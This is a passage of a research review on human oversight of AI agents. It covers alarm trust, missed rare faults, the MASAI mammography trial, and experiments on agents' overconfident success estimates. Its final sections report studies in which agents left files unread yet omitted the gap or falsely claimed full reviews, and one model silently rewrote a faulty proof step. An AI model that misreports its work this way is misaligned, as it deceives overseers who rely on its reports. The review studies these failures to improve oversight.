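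Matching is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and all mistakes are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% to match that rate is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Matching is even worse when missing a failure is much worse than making an extra check. The engineer should open all 118 tasks that the weaker flags marked, although only 24% of them had failed. If she matched, she would open about 28 tasks and find only about seven of the 28 failures.

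Marking some flags as urgent may not help much. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the experiment, reports that an alarm's urgency changed response rates only modestly.

Letting people check the alarm helped more. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants and alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When at most half of the alarms were real and participants could not check them, most participants ignored many of them. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. The improvement was smaller when they had an additional task. This suggests attaching the evidence to an agent's flags, such as the failed test or the relevant step in the trace, and leaving the reviewer enough time to look at it.

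### Missing faults that are rare

A person who does open a task may still miss the fault, especially if faults are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, which reviews the experiment, reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that people stop searching sooner after many correct "nothing here" answers.

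Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* found a partly different cause for these misses. Twenty people looked for a tool among other objects, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of targets when half the images contained a tool and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, respectively. Many had noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit. An undo option is therefore an easy safeguard to add wherever people approve work quickly.

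That kind of haste is a less likely explanation in medicine, where radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. That raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

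In the engineer's queue, 47% of the tasks with stronger flags had failed, compared with 2.4% of the unflagged ones. Those rates are close to the ones in the common and rare conditions of the laboratory experiments. The experiments did not test whether code review works like visual search, but if it does, she will find a smaller share of the failures in her random checks than in her flagged tasks.

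Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at spotting an AI agent's usual mistakes could similarly overlook a rare one.

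Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases to measure how many faults reviewers miss. An engineering team could do the same with patches it knows to be faulty. The method looks less promising as a way to help people find more faults, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, since operators would stop trusting the system. The planted cases should therefore test the reviewer without counting against the agent.

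### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that a machine's score can direct human attention well comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also provided decision support to the radiologists as they read.

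*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, each examination had about 1.12 readings on average instead of two, so only about one in eight got a second reader.

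These figures could not show how many cancers the screening had missed. For that, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years after a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in *The Lancet*:

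| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support (roughly 82 cancers against 93). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction due to the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and they did.

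Sensitivity rose significantly, mostly because screening found more cancers. The rise does not mean that screening missed significantly fewer. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but according to the European position paper, most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and a real clinical benefit is more likely.

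Even on a cautious reading, the radiologists did much less work and the results were at least about as good.

### Why it worked, and what agents lack

MASAI did not test which parts of its design mattered, but researchers had good reason to trust the score before the trial began. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system's score on cancers that radiologists had not caught, using the earlier screening mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. An equivalent test for a coding agent would need a collection of its past silent failures, which few teams are likely to have.

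Testing a score only on failures that people have already found can be very misleading. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening got the top score of 10, but only 40.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, did. Software updates may not close the gap. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of a commercial model gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older version, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no score could have caught all of them. An agent's silent failures may be similar if the trace lacks the information that would reveal them.

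The score was also used for only one task, looking for breast cancer in one kind of image, so past results were a good guide to new ones. An office agent might reconcile invoices and draft contracts, and a score of 9 need not mean the same thing for both. A company could test its scores separately for each common type of task, but it would have little evidence about the unusual ones.

The most important difference from supervision by exception is that a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the Norwegian data, 69 of the 949 cancers found at screening, about 7%, had a score below 10 and would have been missed if nobody had read those examinations. Two radiologists had read them, and for 21 of the 69 cancers only one of the two had thought the image suspicious. If either was equally likely to be the one who noticed, using a single reader for low scores would have missed ten or eleven cancers,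 about 1% of the 949. Reading every image also gives radiologists the daily practice that Bainbridge's operators lacked.

AI can also add to human review without replacing any of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. A software team could similarly have a second model check patches that a person has already approved, but this would not save any reviewing time.

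Finally, missed cancers are usually found later, when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Her diagnosis goes into medical records that researchers can compare with the earlier mammogram. Even so, the MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and did not publish its interval cancer results until January 2026. Crashes and bug reports are a partial equivalent in software, since they can sometimes be traced to a particular patch. But a wrong figure in an agent's market summary may never be noticed.

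An employer could still borrow the trial's design by randomly assigning finished tasks either to full review or to review of flagged cases only. MASAI needed over 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, but if reviewers missed failures in 2% of tasks in one group and 8% in the other, about 200 tasks per group would usually be enough to show the difference. Somebody would then have to re-examine every task equally thoroughly, without knowing which review it had received.

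## Experiments on agents' estimates of their own success

Researchers could trust the mammography score because they had already compared it with known cancers. An agent's stated confidence needs the same kind of test, in which researchers give the agent tasks with checkable results, ask it to estimate its chance of success, and compare its estimates with what happened.

### A hundred coding tasks

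Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's tests.

The estimates came from a separate agent built on the same base model as the agent doing the work. It could read files and the version history and search the code, but it couldn't run anything. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the repository. During the work, it also saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. A bug-finding reviewer saw the same patch and was told to look for problems before giving its estimate.

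| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

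All the average estimates in the table were far too high, and the ordinary review ranked working patches above failed ones only slightly more often than chance. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

The agents also erred mainly by overestimating their success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. With the ordinary review, if the software engineer opened every patch that scored below 70% and accepted the rest, she would never open 72% of the failed patches.

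Under her own review rule, she would open all of them. A patch with a 35% chance of being right has an expected loss of $260, while a perfect review costs $20. A high score doesn't change that comparison much. Of the patches that Gemini scored near 100%, only about 20% worked.

### Why seeing the patch may not help

In all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had strictly more information. The evidence is weak because none of the differences was statistically significant, and if seeing the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would all go in the same direction one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

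It is still surprising that seeing the patch didn't clearly improve the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a plausible patch judges how plausible it looks and stops thinking about how hard the task was. Their example is a task to add a setting for a new dark-mode policy to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the option's exact name in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without an outside reference. The agent that reviewed the finished patch saw a new value, handling for the right software version and logic that seemed sound, and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

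The jump from 45% to 82% multiplied the odds of success by about 5.6. By Bayes' rule, that was justified only if patches that looked like this one were 5.6 times as common among working patches as among failed ones. Coding agents write tidy code whether or not it works, so the real ratio was probably much closer to 1. The reviewer also couldn't run the browser, and a patch with the wrong option name looks as tidy as one with the right name, so it learned almost nothing about the most important risk.

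### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Ordinary reviewers mostly noted a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, a one-line patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the line matched the ones for other identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that a later function would leave the new field out of the response. It gave the patch, which also failed, a 25% chance.

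Across all tasks, the bug-finding instruction reduced the share of failed patches with an estimated chance of success of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. An engineer who reviews every patch with an estimate below 70% would see 55% of the failures instead of 28%. But she would also review more good patches, because their estimates fell too.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction did little more than subtract a constant. Gemini's estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones (18 points against 5), as did Claude's (16 against 8). This suggests that those two reviewers found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

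Subtracting a constant from every estimate doesn't require a second review. Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated estimates into success rates, to GPT's ordinary reviews. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt left it at 0.30. The error would probably be higher than 0.01 on new tasks, since the success rate in a sample of 100 has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Even so, rescaling clearly corrected the level of GPT's estimates better than the bug-finding prompt did.

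The rescaling preserved the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The engineer would learn that about 65 of the 100 patches had failed, but hardly anything more about which ones.

Asking several models the same question doesn't solve this either. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely than not to succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A bias towards their own work doesn't fully explain the problem. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51% on average), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% against 72%).

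### Doubt during the work

A falling estimate looks like a useful warning. In the same experiments, Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through a run, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. GPT's averages at the same points were 67%, 63% and 47%. The estimates fell on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's.

The agents' estimates also fell on successful tasks, by about as much as on failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so stopping the runs with the biggest drops would have discarded somewhat more good work than bad. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at halfway and stayed there.

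Claude's halfway estimates also show that good calibration can be misleading. Their average was only ten points above the true success rate, and their calibration error of 0.19 was the lowest in any of the Claude results. But their AUROC was 0.52, which means they distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance. Calibration looked good because Claude's average estimate was falling during the runs and happened to be near the true success rate at the halfway point.

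### Accepting and declining paid tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on models' estimates of their own success. In the simplest, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Most models were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

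The researchers then tested whether these estimates led to sensible decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one Python problem. A model that accepted earned $1 if its code passed all the tests and lost $1 if it didn't, so a contract with a chance of success p was worth 2p − 1 dollars on average. Declining cost nothing. Half the problems were ones that every model had solved and half were ones that none had, which probably made them easier to tell apart than ordinary work. A model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

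After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. This made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, whose profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier, accepting only about half the contracts from the fifth one on, and made a growing profit. Yet it got no better at telling which problems it could solve, and its estimates of its chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after it had failed about half the time.

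Sonnet could profit from declining contracts because its estimates ranked them somewhat better than chance. Suppose a model declines the half of the contracts with the lowest estimates, and 65% of the rest succeed. It then earns 30 cents per contract accepted, or 15 cents per contract offered. With a random ranking, it would earn nothing however many it declined. An engineer deciding which tasks to delegate can also gain from a stricter threshold, but only if the agent's estimates rank tasks better than chance.

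Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions matched their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the estimate that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models were risk-averse, generally accepting a contract only when they estimated better than even odds of success. Their decisions were sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

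*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* appears to contradict this. In that study, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult questions to answer or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide changed almost nothing.

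The two results are consistent if models use roughly the same confidence cut-off whatever the stakes. The contracts always had equal gains and losses, so a fixed cut-off a little above 50% looked rational. The same cut-off is far too low when the penalty for a mistake is 100 times the reward for a right answer. The tendency may not be universal, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better decisions from GPT-5-mini when they stated the penalties and allowed more reasoning.

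It is safer for the supervisor to ask for the agent's confidence and apply the threshold herself. When Wang and colleagues did this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, all ten models in their results scored better at penalties of 10 or more. They still lost points on average because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89%, about 50 percentage points above its accuracy.

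### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The remaining experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call. All of them were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. But their confidence on the other tasks slowly rose too, and the ranking ended up worse than at the start.

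Kaddour and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with confidence falling during the work. There are several likely reasons:

| | Confidence rose in the Sonnet models (Barkan and colleagues) | Confidence fell (Kaddour and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the estimate | The agent doing the work | A separate agent reading the steps so far |
| What the prompt emphasised | Chance of finishing with the remaining tool calls, from a budget described as more than enough | Whether the approach was sound, and any signs of confusion |
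| What the later estimates covered | More and more finished work, since a finished task kept its last estimate | Only unfinished work, up to three quarters of the way through |

The difference between finished and unfinished work may matter most. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average estimate was 17% three quarters of the way through a run but 61% for the finished patch. Nothing suggests that the last quarter of the work was so much better than the rest. A reader sees something that looks like a solution only when the run is finished. However, the prompts, the tasks and most of the models also differed. Asking the working agent and an outsider the same question about the same half-finished runs would separate these explanations.

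Changes in the agent's confidence are therefore not good evidence of whether a run is going well or whether the engineer should stop it.

### Are later models better?

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these experiments, and some are well calibrated on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Opus 4.6 was, if anything, slightly underconfident.

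This doesn't carry over reliably to long tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting, then had each model attempt every task 32 times. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The other two models, which are small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

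In one task about authentication over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A confidence threshold that suits one agent can therefore fail completely when a company switches to a cheaper agent.

The gap can be much larger on tasks at the edge of what a model can do. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, removed 13 as unsuitable, mostly because they were already solved or had faulty statements. The model solved nine of the other 87, or 10.3%, against an average estimate of 61.7%.

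| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model settled nine of the 87 open conjectures, and its confidence ratings were useful for ranking them, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures, but should not expect most of those attempts to succeed.

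The selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A list of problems that a model rates above 50% will contain many that it has overrated, even if its errors average zero over all problems. The AUROC is also a rough figure, because there were only nine successes and some of them relied on the same argument. But the failures resembled the qutebrowser patch. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible step towards a proof for a complete proof. The conjecture it rated at 90%, for instance, depended on a set of inequalities that it failed to prove.

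### Chess with a hidden piece

Confidence also matters while an agent works, because it may act on beliefs that nobody checks. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant in which one piece is secretly royal and capturing it wins the game. A player can transfer royal status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the royal one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was.

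Four other configurations did better, but on very few captures. GPT-5-mini was right in two of 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in four of eight, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 22% and 79%. Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated model in ConfidenceBench, so its result is weak evidence about stronger models.

None of the methods Joshi tried for predicting which of the opponent's pieces was royal, including one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat giving each piece the same probability. The model can't be blamed for failing to find the royal piece, but it could have given every piece a low probability. An agent that says "I can't tell" in such a case gives its supervisor accurate information.

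In one game, the model gave a 70% probability that the royal piece was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that was the royal piece. A record of results alone would show the win but not the mistaken estimate. Similarly, a coding agent's patch can pass its tests even if the agent's explanation of the bug is wrong, and the next patch based on that explanation may fail.

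### The best results come at the end of the work

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that confidence ranked successes above failures much better than in the other studies. They gave five models difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The figure at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures they tested averaged above 0.60.

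They attribute the weak early figures to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence slipped from 70% to 55% as it tried searches that it later dropped, then jumped to 85% when it opened the right person's page.

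The agents were still overconfident at the end of their runs. They estimated a 65% chance of success on average, but about 62% of the runs failed, and the calibration error was 0.34. However, their estimates ranked the runs well enough to be useful. With a rule that flags every run whose final confidence is below 90%, 88% of the flagged runs had failed, and the flags caught 76% of all failures. In a queue of 1,000 such runs, the rule would flag about 535 and catch 471 of the 620 failures. The other 149 would be among the 465 unflagged runs, a failure rate of 32%. That is about half the original rate, but the engineer in our example can leave a task unopened only if its failure rate is below 5%. Applied halfway through the runs, the same rule would flag about 930 of the 1,000.

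One reason these agents did so much better than the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues may be that research questions are easier to check, because an agent can compare a candidate answer with every clue in the question. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues also found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of command-line tasks. In those tasks the agents could run their work and see the output, whereas the reviewers could only read the coding patches. If that made the difference, an estimate from an agent that has tested its own work deserves more weight than one from a second agent that has only read it.

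Part of the good ranking may come from agents recognising hard tasks rather than failed attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents to give better estimates, warns that a score pooled over many tasks reflects differences in difficulty as well as real foresight. Ranking by difficulty still helps someone with a queue of different tasks, but it doesn't help them decide whether to accept a particular attempt.

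Suvarna and colleagues tested that ability separately by showing models 32 attempts at the same task and asking which had succeeded. On the easier set of tasks, a random choice was right 42% of the time and a perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time, about half of the possible improvement over random choice. Qwen3.5-9B, which had produced the attempts, was right 54% of the time. On one task, it judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

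### Failures the agent cannot see

An agent can lower its estimate of success only if it has some sign that its work may be wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in a company's business-management software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. It could correct a misspelt field name because the mistake produced an error message, but violations of company policy usually produced no error message.

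Repeating the task may not expose this kind of failure. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models several times on 50 software tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches worked. Of its failed runs, 68% were on tasks where it submitted a plausible patch in all five attempts and none passed. The agent had misread the task in the same way each time, so a supervisor who treats agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would trust these failed patches most.

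### What a single probability leaves out

The same estimated chance of success can call for very different amounts of review. Suppose an agent gives a task with ten parts a 60% chance of success. If it is sure of nine parts and gives the tenth a 60% chance, an engineer can remove nearly all the doubt by checking the tenth. If it gives each part a 95% chance, the overall chance is still about 60%, assuming the parts are independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but the engineer has to check all ten.

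The 45% estimate for qutebrowser was useful mainly because of the sentence that came with it. Someone with access to Chromium's documentation could have looked up the option's name in a few minutes without reading the patch. The 82% estimate also came with reasons, but they only described what was good about the patch and included nothing to check.

She also can't tell from a low estimate what to do. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, distinguishes several problems that need different responses. If a necessary detail is missing, the agent should ask for it. If a request is ambiguous, it should point out the ambiguity instead of picking a reading. If the instructions contradict each other, it should refuse and explain why. If it lacks a tool that the task needs, it should notice this while planning and not produce an approximation. Any of these problems could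 lead to an estimate of 40%, and for most of them, checking the finished work more closely would be the wrong remedy.

The probability also doesn't show how bad a failure would be or what the agent counted as success. For the same patch, the probability that the tests pass may be very different from the probability that the customer can log in. Along with the number, the engineer can ask the agent which part it doubts, why it doubts it and how it defines success. This would have helped with qutebrowser, where the agent was aware of what it didn't know. But an agent that has misread the task will list doubts about the wrong task.

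## Experiments comparing agents' reports with what they did

An agent that has misread a task can't warn anyone about it. Unfinished work should be easier to report. If an engineer asks an agent to review 200 files and it opens 150, its own trace shows that it didn't open the other 50. If the agent doesn't report this, an engineer who relies on exception reports will not look for the gap.

### Five reviews that agents could have finished

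Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Each task asks for a one-page brief on a folder of files and for a statement of how the agent scoped its review. The researchers planted defects in the files:

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | Full card numbers kept and returned |
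| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A permission check on only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step |
| Sprint planning from a team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup that reports success while failing |

No tools were broken and no files were missing. The largest folder took up only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. Those models and four with downloadable weights each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

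To find out what each agent had read, the researchers identified the lines that appear in only one file. They counted a file as touched if any of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call. The rule is lenient because a search that returns one line of a long file is enough.

Runs that left files untouched then went to a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of untouched files. It sorted the runs into three groups:

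- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 said in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
- **Omission:** the agent neither disclosed the gap nor claimed to have read everything. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully said that it had compiled all 221 modules of the payments service. But compiling a module doesn't show its contents to the agent, which had left 85 of them unopened.
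- **Explicit overclaim:** the agent claimed a full review that its own trace contradicts. Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs in full after touching one.

The researchers collected eight judgements of each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a run was an omission or an overclaim. The judgements were fairly consistent on whether the agent admitted a gap, although agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

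### Most gaps went unreported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims (false claims of a full review) misleading. The two categories together made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The split between them varied by model, with 36 overclaims and no omissions for Opus 5, compared with eight overclaims and 54 omissions for Grok-4.6.

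Suppose the engineer reopens the 152 runs with an admission and accepts the rest. Of the 988 runs she accepts, 622 (63%) are incomplete, only five percentage points fewer than if she had chosen which runs to reopen at random. Explicit claims of a full review are also unreliable. Even if all 366 agents that touched every file made this claim, 409 of the 775 claims would be false.

The problem also occurs outside file reviews. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Both the builders and the agents they delivered repeatedly claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted the claim.

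The lenient rule counts some incomplete work as complete. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run that the rule counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs, but it had received only 57% of the lines.

However, the tasks were unusually demanding. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The 67.9% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary work. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found false or unsupported claims in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions.

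### What the agents missed

An unread file matters most if it contains something important. The planted defects show how often agents missed such things:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came from not reading the relevant lines, rather than from making the claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim did harm by giving users no reason to look further. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, but they warned their users that the review was incomplete.

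The agents missed 1,702 defects in total, and only 22% of these were in runs with an admission. A perfect recheck of those runs would therefore not find the other 78%.

A simple software check that compared the list of files with the tool output, as the researchers did, would do much better. It would flag all 774 incomplete runs whatever the agents reported, and those runs contained 80% of the missed defects. The check only works if someone can list the task's scope in advance, which is easy for a file review but hard for "find out why customers are leaving".

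It would also miss defects that agents read and failed to report. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

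### Dividing the work among subagents

One remedy for incomplete reviews is to divide them among subagents, helper agents that each do part of the work. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks, telling them to use subagents in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
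| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

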